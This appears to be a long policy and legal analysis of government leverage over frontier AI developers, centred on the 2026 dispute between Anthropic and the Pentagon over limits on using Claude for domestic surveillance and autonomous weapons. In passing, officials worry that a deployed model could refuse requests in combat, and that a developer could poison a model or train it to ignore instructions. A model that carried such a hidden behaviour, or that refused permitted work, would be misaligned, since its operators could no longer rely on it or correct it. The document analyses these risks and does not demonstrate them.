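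In *AI 2027*, the government bargains for the companies' consent. OpenBrain cooperates because it sees the executive branch as the only body able to stop it, and because the White House can cut red tape or slow its competitors. A note to the scenario says that taking the data centers would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, but suggests that the government might buy them off. This is plausible for companies losing the race, since joining the winning project may be worth more to them than staying independent. *AI 2027* doesn't cover what would happen if the leading company refused a demand on principle.

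Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a more readable style, guessed what the trigger would be in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He expected AI to scare people with hacking before bioterrorism, partly because models were improving especially quickly at writing code.

### Designs for a central or shared project

Other writers asked how a public project should work if one were created. Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would train the largest models at highly secure sites. It would start as a pilot, expand as it produced results and eventually absorb the remaining private projects.

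High costs would put pressure on developers to join. Belfield noted that a training run in 2030 might use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 and need five gigawatts of power, the output of the largest nuclear plants. Few companies could pay for that. Governments could also reserve advanced chips for developers that joined. As Belfield acknowledged, the plan depends on progress continuing to require enormous amounts of computing. It also depends on private investors running out of money before the developers do.

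He also outlined a plan that kept development private but regulated. The requirement to notify officials of a large training run could become a requirement to get their approval, and regulators might eventually decide whether a company could release a model. Both plans rely on control over chips, so a company that refused oversight could not get enough of them.

Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether a centralized project was likely or desirable. She noted that the Defense Production Act, read literally, might let the president compel contracts and control the distribution of computing power, which could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Her design needs little consent from the companies and focuses on restraining the government once it has control. A board of technical experts, with authority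 from Congress, would have to approve each new training run. Staff could report dangers through a protected channel or halt work in an emergency.

### What the Constitution allows

All of these plans assume that the government can legally tell a private company what it may release or publish. Mark and Scher examined that assumption in September 2025 and found that requiring licenses for models would be easier to defend in court than classifying research.

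Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the parts of an AI system differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and use them to explain ideas to each other. It probably also protects text that people produce with a model, as their own speech. It probably does not protect model weights, which are closer to the object code in *Bernstein*. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions, so they advise lawmakers to assume that the protection is strong.

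A license to release a model would then be an administrative form of prior restraint. Courts accept such systems if they have four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- prompt decisions
- review by a judge
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal

The encryption export rules that Bernstein challenged failed several of these tests. How strictly courts would review a licensing law would also depend on what it regulated. If the law applied regardless of the content of a model's output, the government would have to show that it was substantially related to an important public interest. If it targeted particular content, such as instructions for making a virus, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet the higher standard in some cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*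 (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

Classifying private research is harder, because an order that stops independent researchers from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. To get such an order, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

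The government has met that test once in a comparable case. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher point out that the judge had evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. Officials who wanted to suppress an AI paper in 2025 had no comparable evidence and would have been asking a court to rely on a prediction.

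The president also needs authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission in a statute to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system. They conclude that neither the Defense Production Act nor any existing agency's powers would be enough.

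Even with a new statute, the ordinary procedure for making a rule is slow. White House review can take 90 days, public comment up to 60 and a final review another 90. Those steps add up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and a complex rule may need six months for comment alone. Congress could shorten the process, and there are exceptions for military matters and emergencies. Otherwise, developers could release a new generation of models before the rule for the previous one is finished.

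### The forecasts against 2026

The forecasters were right that national security would drive the government's actions, and that the government would press developers before trying to take ownership of them. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But the government did not introduce licensing. A presidential order in June 2026 gave officials early access to some advanced models and expressly ruled out licensing or approval before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

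Some predictions are not yet due. Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, and most of *AI 2027* takes place next year.

| Forecast | What 2026 bore out | What it missed, or what has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Heavy involvement by national security officials; defense contracts as a main link | No merger of developers or move to a secure site |
| Soft nationalization | Separate, partial levers; private ownership; limits on foreign access | Expected the government to restrict military uses, not the developer |
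| *AI 2027* | Pentagon contracts as a channel of control; the Defense Production Act as a threat | Expected the leading developer to cooperate; gave courts almost no part |
| Belfield | Government access to some models before release | Expected chip supply to be the lever; access remained voluntary |

None of these forecasts described a developer that sold its model to the military and then refused to drop its limits on use. They assumed that the government would be more cautious than the developer, or at least would want more restrictions. The list of levers for soft nationalization includes a government ban on autonomous weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on limits of this kind, and the Pentagon wanted them removed.

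The forecasts also left out the use of procurement law to punish a developer. The debate over licensing and classification was about rules for the whole industry, which the president would need Congress to pass. But a government that is already a customer can act against a single supplier under existing law. One such power, the supply chain risk designation, was available before any of these forecasts appeared.

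## The quarrel over military use and the ultimatum, 2024 to February 2026

Anthropic reached the military's classified networks through other companies. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir, which makes data analysis software for the armed forces, and with Amazon's cloud business, which runs secure computing for the government. Claude became the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and in February 2026 it was still the only one in use there.

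The direct agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, paid Anthropic to work out uses for Claude with the Pentagon and eventually to design a prototype. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same ceiling, but the military used their models only on unclassified systems. Anthropic had also done more than its rivals to place engineers with its customers. A senior Pentagon official later called the company "deeply embedded" in the department, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

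### From exceptions to "all lawful uses"

That official was Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who joined the Pentagon in May 2025 as under secretary for research and engineering and took charge of its AI work in August. He read Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration, and thought the terms of use too restrictive. By his account on a podcast, summarized in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he then spent about three months putting scenarios to the company. Anthropic offered one exception for a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and another for a swarm of drones. Michael decided that exceptions could not work, because he could not foresee every use of AI over the next 20 years. He then began asking all the AI suppliers to accept "all lawful use."

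Anthropic dates the demand to the fall of 2025 and links it to separate talks about GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon first asked the company to drop its usage policy for that platform, then later in the year extended the demand to every present and future use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to most of this but kept two restrictions. It disputes parts of Michael's account, but the two versions are fairly consistent. In both, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions in particular cases, and the Pentagon no longer wanted to have to ask for them.

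On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned this negotiating position into an order. In an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. A few days later, in a speech at SpaceX in Texas, he dismissed AI models that "won’t allow you to fight wars," The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The order was a commitment of the kind Schelling described, because after publicly setting one standard for every supplier, Hegseth could not easily exempt one of them.

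The same memorandum made the Pentagon more dependent on its suppliers. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases, so the military would lose more if a developer withheld its newest model. He also told program managers to build systems with quickly replaceable parts, but that would help little until a rival's model was running on the classified networks.

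In early January US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. News organizations later reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had then asked Palantir whether Claude was involved. The official said the way the executive asked implied disapproval because troops had shot people. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed any specific operation with the Pentagon and had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

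Neither account describes Claude refusing to do anything during the raid. Michael recalled worrying about what would happen if a guardrail caused a refusal in a similar fight and left American troops at risk. He took the question to Hegseth and described the result as a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who saw how much they depended on one software supplier with no alternative.

### The two restrictions

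Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each restriction.

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, so it should weaken as models improve. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he thought current frontier models were too unreliable and that proper oversight did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic adds in its complaint that it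 never trained or tested Claude for such weapons.

Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work but objected to domestic surveillance, and that objection grows stronger as models improve. US agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life across the whole population. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, the law has not caught up with the technology, and he openly asked for a limit that Congress had not enacted.

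Anthropic also argued that its restrictions had not harmed the military. The Pentagon had accepted them in earlier contracts, and Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, they had not slowed the adoption of Claude. But the company would know of a problem on the classified networks only if a customer reported one.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael's main argument was that a company that adds its own limits on military use to the government's rules is making policy that belongs to elected officials. He told reporters that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Voters who dislike how the military uses AI can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not a supplier. If Anthropic may rule out autonomous weapons, a company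 with very different politics could rule out the defense of an ally its owner disliked.

The Pentagon also had a practical objection to setting limits in advance. The senior official who spoke to Axios said that many uses fell in a gray area and that officials could not negotiate them one at a time. Michael gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Few people would object to such a weapon, even if it were fully autonomous. Against a hypersonic missile, a human operator might be too slow to help. A general ban covers cases like these unless the supplier grants an exception, and soldiers under attack cannot wait for one.

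Finally, officials said they had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared. Michael told CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that the law and Pentagon policy already prohibited those uses. He would not put the same prohibitions in a contract, saying the military had to prepare for what China might do and should not promise a company that it would hold back.

The democratic argument is strongest against a supplier that tries to approve or veto particular operations, which Anthropic said it had never done. It is weaker against a supplier that states its terms beforehand and leaves the buyer free to choose another. Anthropic was in between, since the Pentagon had no alternative supplier for its classified networks. Congress had passed no detailed rules for military AI, so "any lawful use" left much of the decision to the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons.

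Michael's assurance about surveillance is also hard to reconcile with his complaint on the podcast that Anthropic did not want the military to use its AI to "bulk-collect public information on people." That is close to the lawful practice that worried Amodei. So the two sides disagreed about an actual use of the AI as well as about who should have the authority to forbid it.

New contract terms also would not have removed the danger that Michael saw after Venezuela. They would have stopped Anthropic from objecting to a use, but not changed the weights of the model already on the network. That model could still refuse a request because of its training, or make a mistake. More testing and a second supplier would better protect soldiers from those failures.

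### The ultimatum

The threats became public in mid-February. On February 15, Axios reported that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic, though a senior official admitted that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government work. The next day, a Pentagon source said the department was close to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and would make the company "pay a price." Michael was friendlier in public on February 19, when he called Anthropic a national champion and said he hoped it would change its mind, as Google had after leaving Project Maven.

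On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon, along with Michael, the deputy secretary, the department's top lawyer and two other officials. He praised Claude. He also demanded a signed document giving the military full access to it by the end of the week, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*. Officials set the deadline at 5:01 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, February 27. If Anthropic refused, it faced three threats:

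- The Pentagon would cancel its contract. The July agreement was small for what Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described as a $380 billion company.
- Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Companies that work with the Pentagon would have to certify that they did not use Claude in that work. This could frighten off private customers, whose business was worth far more than the contract.
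- The government would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) and make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was threatening either to cut ties with Anthropic and designate it a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). A senior Pentagon official later told reporters that Hegseth would use the DPA and also make the designation.

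The DPA threat addressed a weakness in the Pentagon's position. Before the meeting, a defense official had told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now." Cancelling the contract would punish Anthropic but also deprive the military of Claude, so the cost to the government of carrying out that threat (*C* in the bargaining test) was high. If the DPA worked, the Pentagon could override Anthropic's refusal and keep Claude. Officials told Michigan Public (2026) that they planned to keep using Claude regardless of what the company wanted.

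### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth's threat probably rested on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which contains the act's powers of compulsion, rather than on the information-gathering power behind Biden's reporting order. Agencies regularly use the Title I power to put defense orders first, including orders for software.

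Title I also lets the president require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a defense contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. In the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents had barely used allocation since Korea, so judges have few precedents to guide them.

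The effect of these powers on Anthropic would depend on what the government ordered. Its legal position would be strongest if it demanded the existing model on the existing terms, which would only give it priority over other customers. A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue that the act is for speeding up the supply of ordinary commercial products, and that its military model was custom software. That would be a weak defense for a company already supplying the model. But such an order would have gained the Pentagon very little, because Amodei had promised to keep supplying Claude on his proposed terms for as long as the military needed it. The order would mainly be useful for stopping a developer from withdrawing.

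The dispute was over the harder case, an order for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that the product is unchanged, since the weights and capabilities stay the same, and that the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service. It offers no customer a version of Claude without them, so the government would be ordering something the company does not sell.

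Commerce Department regulations partly support Anthropic. A company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can direct otherwise, and it answers to the president who would issue the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought neither side's argument was a "slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation favored the government somewhat. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, expected the government to lose. According to Grantham-Philips in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, he pointed out that no president had used the act to dictate a company's terms of service.

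The major questions doctrine gives more weight to a lack of precedent, which would otherwise prove little about a power that presidents have hardly used for anything in 70 years. When the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts treated the novelty of the claimed power as a sign that Congress had not granted it. He also found no exception to the doctrine for national security laws, though only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

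The government would have the most trouble defending an order to retrain Claude to remove the refusals in its weights, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal emergency agencies have claimed that the act can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. Baker replied that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could cover training a model.

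The closest precedent is the Apple dispute of 2016, in which the Brooklyn magistrate found that Congress had chosen not to give courts the power to compel such help. The government would have a stronger position under the DPA, which expressly lets the president compel production. It would also face a First Amendment claim. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to reverse them could force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that the Constitution protects some choices companies make through algorithms, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

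There is also a technical objection. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces a different system whose behavior is hard to predict. This is probably too strong as a general rule, since Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to refuse less than the civilian model. The need for willing staff would be a more serious obstacle, as in the Apple dispute.

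Disobeying an order is a crime, so Anthropic could not have ignored one while lawyers argued over it. Bullock expected the company to comply under protest, as the steelmakers had in 1952, and ask a judge for a temporary block, which it might get within days. But Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's mind.

Using the act would also have been politically damaging. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, warned that using it against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support. Republicans had already called Biden's much milder use of the act an overreach. This gave Anthropic some reason to doubt that the government would carry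 out the threat.

### Essential and dangerous at once

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory," because a designation would label Anthropic a security risk while a DPA order would label Claude essential to national security. If Hegseth was offering a choice, as Axios reported, part of this objection fails, because he could threaten two incompatible measures as long as he carried out only one. That defense does not apply to the official who promised both measures together.

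A better reply comes from Michael's worry after Venezuela that a supplier can be dangerous because it is essential. Suppose a hospital has only one generator, and the manufacturer can shut it off during operations it disapproves of. The hospital needs the generator and has good reason to fear the manufacturer. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, accept that a supplier able to restrict uses during military operations creates a single point of failure.

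The reply shows that the two beliefs are compatible, but it justifies much milder measures than the Pentagon threatened. A hospital in that position should buy a second generator. Michael was already doing the equivalent by negotiating with OpenAI, xAI and Google. He said he wanted all of them on the same terms because he needed redundancy. The supply chain law Hegseth had in mind covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that a restriction the Pentagon knew about when it signed the contract is neither sabotage nor subversion. Judges later disagreed about the designation.

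Forced retraining is the hardest demand to reconcile with the Pentagon's fears. Michael said that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions. Anyone who believes this should not want to force that developer's engineers to build the next version. An order that changed only the contract would fit his concerns better, because it would leave the model's weights unchanged and remove the company's right to object.

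### The last two days

The Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language the night before Thursday, February 26. Michael said the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own policies on autonomous weapons. It had also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Schelling recommended this kind of face-saving compromise. Anthropic answered that the text made "virtually no progress" and included legal wording that would let the military set the safeguards aside at will. Similar terms may have been enough for OpenAI, which announced its own agreement for classified work by the end of that week.

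Employees of other AI companies tried to keep the Pentagon from finding a substitute. Fortune (2026) reported on an open letter in which technology workers warned that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in." Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven during the revolt at Google, also criticized the Pentagon's approach and wrote that everyone would lose. But xAI had already signed a contract to bring its model, Grok, into classified systems, although it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude.

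Amodei published his refusal that Thursday, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help with the transition. A source told Axios that some of Anthropic's engineers were already uneasy about military work. Giving way might therefore have lost the company staff and damaged its reputation, especially after Amodei had refused publicly.

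At 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 74 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation at 5:14 p.m. and required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat.

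## The blacklisting and what it cost each side, February to October 2026

The orders that Trump and Hegseth posted on February 27 went much further than the legal documents that followed. Trump told most agencies to stop using Claude at once, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to do so. He said that if Anthropic did not help during that time, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. Hegseth barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic," including activity unrelated to defense.

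Taken literally, Hegseth's ban threatened Anthropic's survival. Amazon and Google supply computing power that Anthropic needs to train and run Claude, and both also sell to the military. They would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### From the posts to the formal notices

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, removed Claude from the AI service it runs for other agencies. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." Over the next week the Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security departments cut off access, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

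News reports date the supply chain designation anywhere from February 27 to March 5, because the Pentagon made it in stages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the sequence from the government's own files:

| Date | Step | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth's post | All business between Anthropic and any military contractor, supplier or partner |
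| March 2 | Emil Michael's four-page memorandum | The reasons for a designation |
| March 3 | Hegseth's signed determination and letter, which Anthropic received on March 4 | Anthropic's products in national security systems, whether it sells them directly or as a subcontractor |
| March 5 | Memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer | Removal from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and a ban covering all defense contracts |

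The Pentagon also announced the designation publicly on March 5, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Many news stories use that date.

The letter was much narrower than the post. It relied on a law that lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. That law gives him no power over other agencies or contractors' unrelated business. The March 5 memorandum was broader than the letter. It covered all Pentagon networks and defense contracts, but it still did not bar defense contractors from using Claude for their private customers.

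The two sides kept negotiating during this time. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The same day, the press published an angry note that Amodei had written to his staff on February 27. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement "safety theater" and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not praising Trump. On March 5, Amodei apologized for the note's tone, but he and Michael never signed a deal.

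### How contractors read the ban

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and the company said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Lockheed Martin was more cautious and said it would follow the direction of the president and the Pentagon and look for other suppliers, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

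Each company's response suited its business. Lockheed depends on military contracts and said it did not rely on any single AI supplier, so dropping Claude did it little harm. Defense is a small part of Microsoft's sales, and the company had good reason to keep offering a popular model to its other customers.

Microsoft was right about the law, as the government later conceded in court, but Lockheed's caution was reasonable too. Hegseth never withdrew the post. When the judge asked whether the government would accept an order blocking the ban on all commercial activity, its lawyer refused and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed." The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could punish a company that ignored the post by giving the next contract to someone else, and the company would struggle to prove why it had lost. Several law firms advised clients to reconsider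 their ties to Anthropic, and trade associations told the court that their members had already terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

### Anthropic's losses

The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. That was at most 0.7% of the company's annual revenue run rate (its current sales projected over a year), which was about $14 billion in mid-February. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the prospectus for the company's November share offering put all contracts with government agencies at less than 1% of annual revenue.

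Anthropic's executives told the court in March that the wider damage could be far greater. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main estimates:

- Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector business, expected to lose more than $150 million a year from current and planned Pentagon contracts. Expected public sector revenue of more than $500 million a year might shrink substantially or disappear.
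- Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said the dispute had disrupted negotiations with financial companies worth about $180 million. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut a $10 million contract in half.
- Smith also said that a partner had switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended an expected $100 million in sales.
- Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." His figure allowed for the chance that some customers would read the ban as broadly as possible.

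Ramasamy and Smith itemized about $450 million in losses, much of it business that Anthropic expected to win but had not yet won. Rao's larger figure was a forecast of what frightened customers might do. The executives also had a reason to describe the harm as severe, because they were asking a judge for emergency protection. But customers were worried, and more than 100 businesses had contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it.

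Investors worried as well. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) described other investors rushing to limit the damage. Rao warned the court that the dispute would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic, which mattered because the company was spending heavily on computing power.

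### Growth after the ban

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the blacklisting, despite fears of a collapse. On March 3, four days after the posts, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put the run rate above $19 billion, up about $5 billion in a few weeks. By October 31 it was $81 billion. Customers spending at least $100,000 a year increased from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

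GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO* describes a funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. In November the company went public at $83 a share, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It raised another $26 billion from private investors at the same price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%.

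Anthropic kept growing despite the blacklisting, but these figures can't show how fast it would have grown otherwise. Most of the increase came from demand for its models, particularly its coding agent, Claude Code. The California court also blocked the measures it was reviewing on March 26, less than a month after they began. More customers might have left if the court had refused.

In its prospectus, the company still treated conflict with the government as a serious danger. It warned of "material revenue losses" from the events of February and said that an export order in June had forced it to switch off two models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company thought its reputation might suffer however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list such risks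 partly to avoid being sued by shareholders, so the warnings are weak evidence of actual losses.

Going public also made the company more vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence. Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A later threat that worried lenders could hurt it much more than a cancelled contract. Amodei nevertheless used the offering to make another public promise, that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure" over the pace of its work.

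### Public and industry support

The dispute also brought Anthropic new users. The company said more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the first week of March. Claude passed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. O'Brien and Toropin attribute the surge to people who sided with the company's moral stance, though a week of front-page coverage would also have attracted people who were just curious.

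The extra sign-ups probably helped Anthropic's reputation much more than its revenue. Many new users of a free app never subscribe, and subscriptions accounted for about a fifth of revenue growth in the first nine months of 2026. Subscription revenue rose by $6.5 billion from a year earlier, while revenue from customers who pay by usage rose by $24.2 billion.

Anthropic drew support from other companies in the industry. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote on March 4 that it was concerned about the use of such a designation in "a procurement dispute." The next day, a group that included the former CIA director Michael Hayden sent Congress a letter of protest, which the Foundation for American Innovation published as *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). Neil Chilson, a Republican and former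 chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the decision "massive overreach."

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies also sided with Anthropic. In a brief to the California court, they argued that the punishment would discourage the people who best understood the technology from discussing its dangers. Amodei's own employees were therefore likely to approve of his refusal.

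### OpenAI's agreement and the new contract terms

Within hours of the posts, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which would in effect replace Claude with ChatGPT on classified systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it soon had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

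Three days before the deadline, Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could turn to many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI's account suggests that at least one of them shared those concerns. The practical difference between the two companies' positions depends on whether such a protection forbids a use even if Congress allows it, or only repeats that surveillance must be legal. A clause of the second kind adds almost nothing to "any lawful use" terms, and the government could still analyze the records of Americans that it can buy without a warrant. With his "safety theater" remark, Amodei charged that OpenAI's safeguards would do little in practice, though he was attacking a competitor and later called his note out of date.

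The Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI. Under Hegseth's January order, any restriction a supplier wanted after July 8 would have been an exception to the standard terms.

Proposed procurement clauses would go further and give the government an irrevocable right to any lawful use of an AI product it buys. Such a clause would change little on a classified network, where the developer already cannot switch off a delivered model. It would matter more for civilian agencies that use a model on the developer's computers, because the developer can cut off their access in minutes. The developer could still withhold its next model unless the clause covered future versions.

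### The military's dependence during the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth ordered the military to stop using Claude. Palantir had built Claude into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. Analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. They also used Maven to prepare one-page briefs for senior officers.

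In early October, former defense officials and contractors told the BBC that the military had been using Claude until the previous week, including in operations against Iran (carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). One source said Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

Anthropic's two restrictions do not seem to have limited this work. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have violated the restrictions. His answer weakens the claim that the restrictions hampered the military and shows how much military use they permitted.

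Replacing Claude took longer than planned. Hegseth's six-month deadline passed on August 27, and the March memorandum's 180-day deadline passed on September 1. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said in mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. On September 10, Michael put the figure at about 90%, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On October 5, about five weeks after the later deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products."

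Michael also said in September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago," which conflicts with what several of the BBC's sources said. He had a reason to describe the change as quick and easy, but most of the sources were anonymous, and some may have known about only part of the system. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, thought the delay showed that AI models are not "plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

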